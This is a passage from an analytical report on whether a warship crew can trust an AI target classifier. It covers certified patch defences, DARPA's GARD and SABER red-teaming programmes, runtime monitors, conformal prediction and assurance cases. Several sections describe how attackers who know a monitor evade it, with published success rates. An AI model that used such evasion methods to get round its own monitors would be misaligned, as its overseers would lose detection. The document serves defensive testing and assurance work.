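This is a strong guarantee against a well-placed sticker, but it requires the classifier to identify the object from most narrow strips of the picture, each taken alone. Strips that show only empty sky or desert don't help it do so. Salman and others say that earlier defences of this kind reduced accuracy and slowed operation. They improved on both with *vision transformers*, networks that process a picture in pieces and still work well when most of the pieces are missing. The National Academies still described guarantees of this general sort as limited to rather restrictive cases and often needing an inordinate amount of computing, though it saw progress.

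The guarantee also covers only patches up to a set width in pixels, but the enemy chooses the patch's physical size, and its width in pixels depends on how far away the camera is. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, a patch two metres wide covered about 36 pixels, well within a 50-pixel limit. If the same camera came about 30 per cent closer, the patch would be wider than 50 pixels and the guarantee would no longer apply, even though a closer view otherwise gives the classifier more detail. The strip guarantee does not cover a second patch elsewhere in the picture, camouflage over the whole vehicle or a wooden dummy. A guarantee for classifying whole pictures also doesn't automatically extend to a detector that must find several vehicles in one scene, or to radar, where a single reflector can affect the echo well beyond its own size.

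### What American defence programmes have produced

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop broader defences, because it said existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). The programme's main contribution to other researchers was a better way to test defences. Its Armory software runs the same attacks repeatedly against different defences and lets researchers change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further. GARD also used APRICOT, a public dataset of real-world patch attacks, and the programme's manager hoped the material would help researchers avoid common mistakes in judging their own defences (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

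DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon planned to wind GARD down in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some of the programme's tools to its Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and against noise added to a system's inputs. This is DARPA's assessment of its own work, and it needs independent testing because other defences fared poorly under adaptive attack. GARD has not publicly produced a guarantee for any weapon system in use.

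When GARD was still new, defence researchers Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that methods for evaluating the security of machine-learning models had "not been sufficiently investigated to date". They also noted that defences which worked for images and spam filtering had limited success in protecting computer networks. This is a reason to doubt that a defence proven on photographs will protect a radar classifier.

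Three years later, the National Academies found that standard research datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks in military operations, and that defences built to stop known attacks did not work against new ones. They said that even on those datasets, nobody understood the trade-off between robustness and performance. They judged that testers could not try every trigger an enemy might have planted by poisoning the training data, and noted that an enemy who merely sees the test data can use it to find ways of making the system fail. They suggested that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, presumably ones kept back until a war so that an enemy cannot study them beforehand.

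DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moved from testing models to testing whole vehicles. At its launch, its manager Nathaniel Bastian, one of Shipp's co-authors, told potential contractors that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". A *red team* plays the enemy. According to his presentation of the same name (Bastian, 2025), the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, test grounds, procedures and guidelines for such teams, and nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. Bastian was seeking bids for a new programme and so had reason to stress what was missing, but the later public record doesn't contradict him.

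SABER's red team combines computed attacks with physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare. It is due first to try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and then to try to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the system, to show how much each level of access helps, and must consider several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when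 an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

The programme measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C),

where this R has nothing to do with the radius above. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres an hour and the red team slows it to 4, so P is 0.4. With T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. DARPA wants R to rise by 40 per cent over the course of an exercise. The red team could achieve this without slowing the vehicle any further, simply by cutting T and C from a total of 0.8 to 0.46. Time and cost do matter to a real enemy, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the vehicle will need to see P separately.

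DARPA has published SABER's aims, methods and schedule, but there seem to be no public test results yet. According to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract on 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts its value at $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests and physical attacks. Results from these exercises would be valuable, but they would concern vehicles navigating terrain and drones on missions, not a ship's classifier separating drones from jets.

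Other recent assessments also find a gap between laboratory scores and performance in war. Meyers concluded that common measures of robustness poorly indicate how a model performs against real attackers. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, proposes an automated search of a simulator for situations in which a system fails, and describes the method as mature enough to transfer to military use. But it lists jamming, spoofing and sensor loss, the conditions a crew would most want engineers to have tried, as next steps.

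### What a passed test permits engineers to claim

Suppose a red team has a copy of the ship's classifier and knows its defences. The team fits drones with whatever reflectors and transmitters it can build in a month, and tries to make them pass for returning jets in front of the ship's actual radar. The classifier labels every drone correctly. The engineers can then claim only that it resisted these kinds of attack, by a team with this knowledge and budget, on this radar and in that weather. The test doesn't establish that the classifier "resists spoofing" in general, because a different team might have found a better attack in a second month.

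A small number of trials can still support a useful claim. If a red team tried to make harmless tracks look hostile and failed in all of eight independent attempts, the result would support the 32 per cent limit from the firing example with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.68⁸ is about 0.046. Thirteen failures without a success would support the 22 per cent limit below which the enemy in the game would give up. It is much harder to be confident that the red team's attempts are as good as the enemy's, and repeating the same trick cannot establish that. Money is therefore better spent on a second team with fresh ideas than on many more flights by the first.

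A mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that a red team would not think to try, but only if the type of attack is described exactly. A crew could use the guarantee "No patch up to 50 pixels wide will change this label" if its camera stayed far enough away to keep the patch within that width and the enemy used only one patch. The National Academies suggests that testing under varied conditions can produce a specific set of environments and limits to pass on to operators, who would then know when they had left the tested range. Engineers also have to keep this information up to date. According to the same study, even an update to a sensor's software can change the data enough to affect a model, so a classifier that passed earlier tests may need testing again.

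## Can the system warn its operator at the moment of decision?

A classifier that passed every test before use may still be wrong about the track on the screen. Engineers can help the crew notice such errors by displaying the classifier's score or adding a *runtime monitor*, which checks during use whether the current output is reliable. Many monitors cope well with ordinary faults, but attackers who know how a monitor works can often get past it. When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor are false.

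### What a score of 0.93 means

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 tracks that it labels with a score of 0.93, about 93 should then have the correct label. To check this, engineers sort test outputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

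ECE = (n₁/N)|a₁ − s₁| + … + (nₖ/N)|aₖ − sₖ|,

where n is the number of outputs in a bin, N the total, a the share that are correct and s the average score. If half the outputs average 0.93 but are right only 85 per cent of the time, and the other half have no gap, the error is 0.04.

A low test error is weak evidence that the classifier's score can be trusted on a spoofed input, because the score mainly reflects how far the input lies from the decision boundary. In the toy classifier described earlier, the enemy changed the drone's two features by 0.15 each, just enough to flip the label. If the enemy changes each by 0.3, z falls to −3.4 and the classifier gives "not hostile" a score of 0.97. An object at the lowest possible height with no radar echo would get a score above 0.9999 for "hostile", even if the training data contained nothing like it. The scores for the known categories add up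 to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these".

An attacker can also change the score without changing the label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked a classifier that sorted pictures into 100 categories with 88.1 per cent accuracy and an average score of 0.916. Small changes to the pictures raised the average score to 0.996, so mistakes looked almost as certain as correct answers. Other small changes lowered the average to 0.465. Lowering a score was easier than raising it. From a starting score of about 0.9, an attacker who could see only the outputs needed about 9 attempts on average to lower it by 0.1 and about 37 to raise it towards 1. The paper cites user studies in which people relied more on a model when its scores were high, which suggests that a falsely high score would make a crew more willing to act on a wrong label.

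### Detectors of unfamiliar and altered inputs

Some monitors measure how closely an input resembles the training data, for example by its distance from groups of training examples inside the network, and raise an alert when it is too different. Researchers usually judge these monitors by their AUROC. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), which tested such monitors on radar images of military vehicles, defines AUROC as the probability that a familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, and a perfect monitor scores 100.

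These detectors can be very good at identifying faulty equipment. In *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026), researchers removed some of a car radar's receiver channels and added noise. One method of estimating uncertainty distinguished the degraded signals from normal ones with an AUROC of 97 to 99 per cent, and another reached 94 to 96 per cent. A ship's crew would benefit from a similar alert when its radar deteriorates.

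Spoofing breaks the assumption that a misleading input looks strange. A drone that flies a jet's approach at a jet's speed looks familiar, so there is nothing unusual to detect. An attacker who knows the detector can also adjust an unfamiliar input until it looks familiar. In one of the tests in *RODEO* (2025), such an attack reduced the AUROC from 83.0 per cent to 0.0, meaning the detector consistently rated unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than familiar ones. Adversarial training of the detector raised the figure under attack to 37.8 per cent, still worse than guessing, but lowered it on unaltered pictures to 75.6. Making the classifier robust does not solve the problem either. *HALO* (2025) argues that training must include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

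Other detectors look for traces of an attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. When the attacker knew about both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy with the detector alone was only 21 to 23 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

A second network can catch more attacks than simpler detectors do. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a copy of the classifier on pictures designed to fool both the copy and the original. During use, this verifier examines the same picture as the classifier, and the monitor raises an alert if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. They compared the verifier with four simpler detectors on three sets of pictures, testing each detector against an attack designed to defeat it. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the verifier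 caught 39 to 47 per cent of the attacks, while the simpler detectors caught between 0 and 2.4 per cent. The verifier's success depended on its special training, without which it missed 99.8 per cent of attacks in one comparison.

The verifier was trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Against an attack that limits the overall size of the change, it caught 62 per cent of the altered pictures in one set but less than 3 per cent in the other two. It is fast enough, taking less than two milliseconds per picture, but engineers have to choose the attacks for training before they know which attack the enemy will use.

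### Disagreement among models

A crew could also compare several classifiers and treat disagreement as a warning. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes the *deep ensemble*, in which engineers train several networks from different random starting weights. A version that needs less computation runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary.

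This helps only if an input that fools one model does not fool the others, the same independence condition that applies to paired sensors. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of the kind that needs less computation, which caught 96 per cent of adversarial examples with 1 per cent false alarms. A later attack designed to make the repeated answers agree got past it 98 per cent of the time. The attack needed notably large changes to the picture, but that offers little protection when the crew has no time to look at it.

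Different starting weights may be too weak a form of diversity. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counted how many distinct altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. For handwritten-digit classifiers, the attacker needed more inputs when the models differed in design, training data and training method than when they differed only in starting weights, as in a deep ensemble. The researchers then retrained 20 of the diverse models on labels from a single "teacher" model. Each model remained about as easy to attack as before, but the attacker needed fewer distinct inputs to defeat most of them. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) also found that attacks transfer better between similar models. A navy that buys three classifiers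 from different companies may therefore gain little if all three were trained on the same recordings.

Combining two networks of different designs still leaves some weakness. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of two such networks and attacked only one of them. The pair's average score fell from 0.92 to between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on the attack.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

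*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels that has a stated chance of containing the correct one. Suppose engineers want that chance to be at least 90 per cent and have 99 tracks whose identity they know and which they did not use in training. For each track they compute

s = 1 − (score for the correct label).

They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, q. During use, the set contains every label with a score of at least 1 minus q. If q is 0.65, a label needs a score of at least 0.35. A track that scores 0.93 for "hostile", 0.05 for "friendly" and 0.02 for "neutral" gets only "hostile". One that scores 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07 gets both "hostile" and "friendly", which warns the crew that the classifier can't separate the two.

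The guarantee assumes that the new track comes from the same source as the other 99. Its value of s is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This is true even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. But the 90 per cent is an average over all tracks. If drones make up 5 per cent of the traffic, the sets could omit the correct label for every drone and still include it for 90 per cent of all tracks.

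An enemy who chooses the new track breaks the symmetry. The disguised drone that scores 0.97 for "not hostile" would get a set containing only that wrong label, and the crew would see no sign of doubt. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), attacks reduced the coverage of sets calibrated on unaltered data below the promised level, while larger sets designed for attacked inputs still met it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also shows how to keep the smaller sets and calculate how far their coverage can fall. Like the guarantees discussed earlier, these methods assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the input.

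Larger sets are also less useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports sets for unaltered pictures in 100 categories that contained the correct label about 90 per cent of the time. The average set had between 8 and 74 labels, depending on the classifier's training. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial training made sets smaller. A ship's crew has only a few possible labels, so a set containing "friendly", "neutral" and "hostile" would always be correct but would not help the crew decide whether to fire.

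### Checks against motion and other sensors

A monitor can also check the label against other information about the object. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement over several video frames fits its label. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96 per cent of attacks on average. *VOGUES* describes a monitor that examines how the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs, move over time. The paper reports a detection rate of 96.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, and says that attackers who know about the monitor need changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks.

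*FlyTrap* (2025) tested both monitors on video from drones that follow a person, and the results were much worse. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm.

| | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scene | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Harmless umbrella in view | Not given | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the monitor | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to evade the monitor | 2.8% | 52.4% |

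The figures for VOGUES may somewhat understate its performance, because the researchers had to rebuild one of its components and adapt it to a different tracking task. VOGUES also reacted more often to a harmless umbrella than to the attack umbrella, which was designed to evade it, so an alarm means little without knowing what else could have set it off. PercepGuard performed worst against an attack it was not built to detect. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes in which the attack slightly shifted an object's apparent position without changing its label.

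These checks assume that the enemy can't make the movement fit the false label. That assumption is strongest where imitation is physically difficult. A drone with a top speed of 150 knots can't pass for long as a jet, however well it copies a jet's echo. But speed doesn't help with the track at 340 knots, which could be a jet or a faster drone. A thermal camera might help, because a false radar echo produces no heat, but it would expose a real drone with a jet-like echo only if it could also tell their shapes apart. Sustained deception is harder to catch than a sudden jump. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposed a motion check for laser sensors but left attacks that continue over many frames to future work.

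### How many alerts are real

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of other inputs. If 1 per cent of 10,000 inputs are attacks, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 inputs. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15 per cent, are real. The AUROC does not show this, and *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that it can mislead when one kind of input is much more common than the other.

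The results are different when attacks are common. The table also includes a monitor that detects only 40 per cent of attacks, roughly the rate Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier achieved in its better tests against attackers who knew about it.

| Share of inputs attacked | Alerts that are real (catches 90%) | Alerts that are real (catches 40%) | Attacks among inputs without an alert (catches 90%) | Attacks among inputs without an alert (catches 40%) |
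|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 67% | 47% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% | 9.5% | 39% |

On a quiet day, a crew can reasonably treat an alert as probably false, but during a raid with heavy spoofing it should take most alerts seriously and also worry about inputs that did not trigger one. An officer who learned to dismiss alerts in quiet weeks would have the wrong habit when a raid began. If only 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, engineers would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half the alerts to be real.

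Repeated checks make false alarms more frequent. If the monitor examines a track at each of 20 radar updates, and its errors are independent, 64 per cent of harmless tracks will set off at least one false alarm. Successive updates resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a monitor that rarely gives false alarms in a test of single pictures could still give them often on a ship.

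An attacker who knows how the monitor works can even turn an alert into evidence against an attack. The simpler detectors in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's study flagged at most 2.4 per cent of the attacks designed against them but about 5 per cent of harmless inputs. If a detector flagged 2 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of harmless inputs, and a tenth of all inputs were attacks, an alert would lower the chance that an input was an attack from 10 per cent to about 4.

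A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how an alert changes the probability that the object is hostile. In the earlier example, the enemy manipulated 10 per cent of harmless tracks, a "hostile" label meant a 0.906 chance of a hostile object, and the crew needed 0.95 to fire. With the monitor that catches 90 per cent of successful spoofs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other tracks, the probability rises to 0.973 if there is no alert and falls to 0.39 if there is one, so the crew should fire on "hostile" labels that come without an alert. If the monitor catches only 40 per cent of successful spoofs, the probability without an alert is 0.933, and the crew should still hold fire. The monitor has to catch at least 62 per cent for the probability without an alert to reach 0.95.

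### An experiment with low-confidence flags

The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported an experiment on how people respond when a classifier marks some of its own labels as doubtful. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 online workers supervised a classifier that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Each participant had five 18-second rounds of 15 pictures. A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Five labels in every round were wrong, and all five had yellow borders. Participants began with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for each label that was wrong at the end of a round.

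For one group, the wrong labels were on cats and dogs, which the model had learned to classify. For the other, they were on squirrels and other small mammals, which it had not learned to classify. Participants knew that the model could classify only cats and dogs.

| Measure | What it means | Errors on other mammals | Errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process perceptions | How well participants felt they understood the way the algorithm works, from five ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 2.85 |
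| Task performance | Wrong labels corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Decision time | Time taken to correct a wrong label | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

When the algorithm flagged animals it had never learned, people felt they understood it better and they worked faster, but they corrected 85 per cent of the errors, compared with 91 per cent without the flags. The groups did not differ significantly in how capable they thought the algorithm was, whether they thought it served its intended purpose, or how willing they were to rely on it.

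Harris and colleagues suggest that participants who saw flags on unfamiliar animals may have become complacent and checked less carefully. This explanation is somewhat awkward because every error had a yellow border, so participants could have found them all by checking only the pictures with borders. The researchers also say the difference was small and may be due to chance. The two groups saw different pictures and had to choose different corrections, which could account for part of the difference.

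Both groups saw flags, so the experiment can't show whether flags are better than none. Harris and colleagues cite their own comparison, unpublished at the time, in which people did better and decided faster with a model that reported its confidence accurately than with one that reported high confidence in everything. The flags in the 2025 experiment were also perfect, and no monitor facing an enemy can be. Some participants checked the green-bordered pictures anyway because they did not trust the algorithm. Those checks wasted effort in the experiment, but they would be sensible if someone could raise the confidence score on a wrong label, as Obadinma and colleagues did.

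The civilians in this experiment had little at stake, and they spent part of the 9 seconds looking through the other pictures. Even so, 9 seconds is a long time when a crew may have about 15 for its whole decision.

### Using the remaining seconds

The simplest response to a warning is for the classifier to abstain by showing "unknown" instead of a label. The crew must still fire or hold fire, and that choice then depends largely on the weapons control status. An enemy can also cause the classifier to abstain. Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that raise a system's stated uncertainty until operators disregard its outputs, and *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that damage to calibration could force a system out of service. With a cut-off of 80 per cent confidence, an attack that lowered the average score to 0.465 would put a yellow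 border around most pictures.

Switching to another sensor is better if the enemy does not control that sensor and the crew has time, as it usually does with the 340-knot track. Against a sea-skimming missile, even changing mode, such as turning off automatic fire in one sector, would force a manual decision that the crew has almost no time to make. Handing the decision to another ship or to headquarters also takes time and may bring no new evidence, because ships share labels over the datalink and the other crew may be looking at the same label.

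Commanders could include alerts in their preset rules. An alert could then block automatic fire near the landing pattern but change nothing for a fast, low track from a direction with no other traffic. A crew under missile attack may not have time to check an alert, unlike the officers who checked their vehicle after a false alert and then carried on.

A warning can also include an explanation, but a written one as long as the misleading explanations described earlier would suit only slower work. A *heat map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the label, is quicker to take in. Obadinma and colleagues compared heat maps from before and after their attacks and saw little or no change, especially when the attack had raised the score, so an analyst checking the map would have found nothing wrong.

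A warning without a reason is faster to read, but it leaves people to guess the cause. In the Air Force experiment, participants who saw warnings on images of cats and dogs attributed them to the lighting, the angle or the breed. A short reason such as "labelled missile, speed 340 knots" takes a second or two to read and gives the officer something to check. Monitors that compare the label with the object's motion can produce such a reason, whereas a detector that measures distance inside a network outputs only a number. The reason is only as reliable as the speed reading, and if the enemy has falsified that too, the monitor will detect no inconsistency and give no warning.

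## What must an argument for relying on the classifier contain?

Tests, guarantees and runtime monitors each supply some evidence about a classifier, but somebody still has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies letting a crew fire based on the classifier's label. An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In their framework, written for the Pentagon, the top claim for any AI system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope".

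### The parts of a case

The argument's top claim states what people may rely on the system to do, and under what conditions. Engineers divide it into sub-claims small enough to test, explain why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim, and back each one with evidence such as a test report. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also lists *side claims*, which state the extra assumptions behind a step in the argument.

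A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected wind shear higher up. A defeater can cast doubt on a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning that connects them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until engineers refute the defeater or change the argument or the system to overcome it.

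A single argument that covers both security and safety can expose gaps between separate reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe a cybersecurity team that checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without asking whether a malicious pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A British defence research notice on Contracts Finder, the government's tender site, describes security assurance as a key barrier to using military AI.

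### York's method for machine learning

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building such cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Engineers carry them out alongside development and return to earlier stages whenever a later one exposes a problem.

They begin with *scoping*, working out what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, given its backup sensors and human overseers. They have to allow for automation bias, so they can't assume that a person will catch every error. In the *requirements* stage, they turn this into measurable requirements. For example, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a person may be at most 10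 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

The *data* stage produces separate sets of examples for development, internal testing and final verification. During *model learning*, engineers train the model and record why they chose its type and settings. In *verification*, people independent of the developers test it on examples the developers have never seen. Mathematical proofs can count as evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof that a label stays the same under pixel changes below 0.06 gives little evidence of how the model performs in rain. Finally, in *deployment*, engineers install the component, plan for its errors and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. They must repeat this stage for every update.

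Engineers end each stage by filling in a template argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

AMLAS covers security only where it affects safety, which deception of a ship's classifier clearly does. But Hawkins and colleagues define robustness in terms of inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed. An attacker poses a different problem, as one of their examples shows. A pedestrian detector with 80 per cent accuracy compensates for its errors by taking a majority vote over several video frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94 per cent of the time, but a patch that fools the detector in every frame would make it wrong every time. Engineers using AMLAS for a ship would therefore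 have to write a threat model into the requirements and have the independent testers attack the classifier.

An argument for relying on a military classifier must address resistance to attacks, because an enemy has every reason to deceive the classifier. Civil projects can sometimes leave this out. For example, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) allows engineers to argue that resistance to attacks is not relevant to a railway-track detector, provided a team of experts approves the reasoning.

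AMLAS seems to have no separate version for security, but it has been used in defence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that AMLAS has supported military guidance. In his talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026) described how the defence company Thales UK aligns its assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and makes that assurance stricter as people play a smaller part in decisions. The talk's summary mentions hazards from malfunctions and unsuitable environments, but not from deliberate deception.

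### A case for a fictional ship

Suppose engineers want to justify using a classifier on the destroyer that guards the carrier. Their top claim is that the crew may fire on a "hostile" label when all of these conditions hold:

- The track is in the eastern sector, away from the carrier's landing pattern, and the ship detects it at least 10 nautical miles away, flying at no more than 500 knots.
- The radar and the IFF equipment have passed a check in the past ten minutes.
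- Commanders estimate that at least half of the unidentified tracks in the sector are hostile, and that the enemy is manipulating at most 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

In *Breaking and Fixing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Tactical Systems*, a presentation from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Bharadwaj sets a higher standard for safety by requiring a logical proof that there will be no unintended engagements under any circumstances. Nobody can prove that about a classifier when the enemy helps to choose its inputs, so the ship's engineers aim for a probability instead. As in the earlier firing example, an object labelled "hostile" must have at least a 0.95 chance of being hostile, or odds of at least 19 to 1.

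If half of the unidentified tracks are hostile and the classifier labels 95 per cent of those "hostile", it must give that label to no more than 5 per cent of harmless tracks. If the enemy manipulates a tenth of the harmless tracks, ordinary errors on 2 per cent of the rest use up 1.8 of these 5 percentage points. That leaves 3.2 points for the manipulated tracks, so no more than 32 per cent of the enemy's attempts may succeed. This calculation links the first two sub-claims in the table to the top claim.

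| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy: the classifier detects at least 95% of hostile tracks and mislabels at most 2% of harmless ones | No errors on 59 hostile and 149 harmless tracks | Tracks are independent and resemble those at sea |
| Stated attacks: at most 32% of attempts make a harmless track look hostile | Eight independent red-team attempts, all failures | The enemy is no better than the red team |
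| Tested range: the display withdraws the label when conditions leave that range | Trials with faults, jamming and unfamiliar aircraft | The change leaves a trace that the monitor can detect |
| Crew response: the crew can check the conditions and decide within 60 seconds | Timed exercises with false labels and alerts | Crews behave in war as they do in exercises |
| Later monitoring: the navy notices if performance gets worse | Logs compared with what each object turned out to be | Someone eventually learns the truth about enough tracks |

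Each number of tests is the smallest that supports its limit with 95 per cent confidence. The time limit is consistent with the speed limit, because an object at 500 knots takes 72 seconds to cover 10 nautical miles. The case does not cover a sea-skimming missile that leaves the crew five seconds to respond.

If the monitor detects conditions outside the tested range, the system needs a fallback. The *White paper* (2026) on military software recommends that a system behave cautiously by default and return control to the operator as soon as possible. On this ship, the display would show "unknown".

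If only one unidentified track in ten is hostile, the classifier must mislabel no more than 0.56 per cent of harmless tracks for the crew to be allowed to act on its label alone. Its ordinary errors could exceed that limit even without spoofing, so the crew should lose this permission when the threat falls.

The 10 per cent limit on manipulation is a guess about the enemy. The engineers would not need it if they could show that at most 5 per cent of attempts at manipulation succeed, because the top claim would then hold even if the enemy manipulated every harmless track. To show this, they would need the red team to fail 59 times instead of eight.

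### Four attempts to defeat it

A software update is a defeater that engineers can answer completely by repeating the tests on the updated system. The testers need fresh tracks each time, because developers who see repeated results on the same tracks will gradually tune the classifier to them. Each retraining at sea would create this problem again. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, from the British defence funding body DASA, mentions a system by the company Advai that automatically retrains models in the field. Under the ship's case, each retrained model would need its own evidence before the crew could act on its labels.

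If the red team tested without a copy of the model, a leak invalidates the sub-claim about attacks, because the enemy then knows more than the testers did. If the team had a copy, its result still stands. Engineers should therefore assume from the start that the model will leak, especially since attackers can approximately reconstruct a model, as Shipp and colleagues point out. If a red team with a copy can't deceive the classifier in a month, that is still weak evidence about what an enemy could do with the same copy in a year. More testing helps, but only replacing the model periodically limits how long the enemy can study it.

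The crew may also ignore alerts. Suppose attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time, contrary to the sub-claim, and the crew relies on the monitor described earlier, which catches 90 per cent of successful spoofs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other tracks. If the crew holds fire at every alert, the labels it acts on are right with a probability of 0.973. That probability falls below 0.95 once the crew ignores more than about 32 per cent of alerts, true and false alike.

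Exercises can measure how many alerts crews ignore, but a crew in an exercise expects trouble, and a crew that has had weeks of false alerts may behave differently. Engineers can remove this defeater by having the software withhold the label whenever the monitor raises an alert, but the crew would then also lose the label on about 5 per cent of the real attackers that the classifier identified correctly.

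The last defeater is the possibility that an enemy could deceive the classifier with a physical pattern nobody has tested, such as a new arrangement of reflectors or an unfamiliar kind of false echo. No evidence can refute this defeater, because testing one more pattern resolves the doubt only about that pattern. A second red team or a different type of sensor makes an unknown attack less likely to succeed, but engineers can't measure by how much.

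They can calculate how much doubt about the top claim is acceptable. Suppose every attack they know of fails, but the enemy may have an unknown pattern that works 80 per cent of the time. If the enemy manipulates a tenth of harmless tracks, the crew may still fire as long as the chance that the enemy has such a pattern is below about 38 per cent. Intelligence officers may be able to judge whether the chance is that low, but no test of the classifier can determine it.

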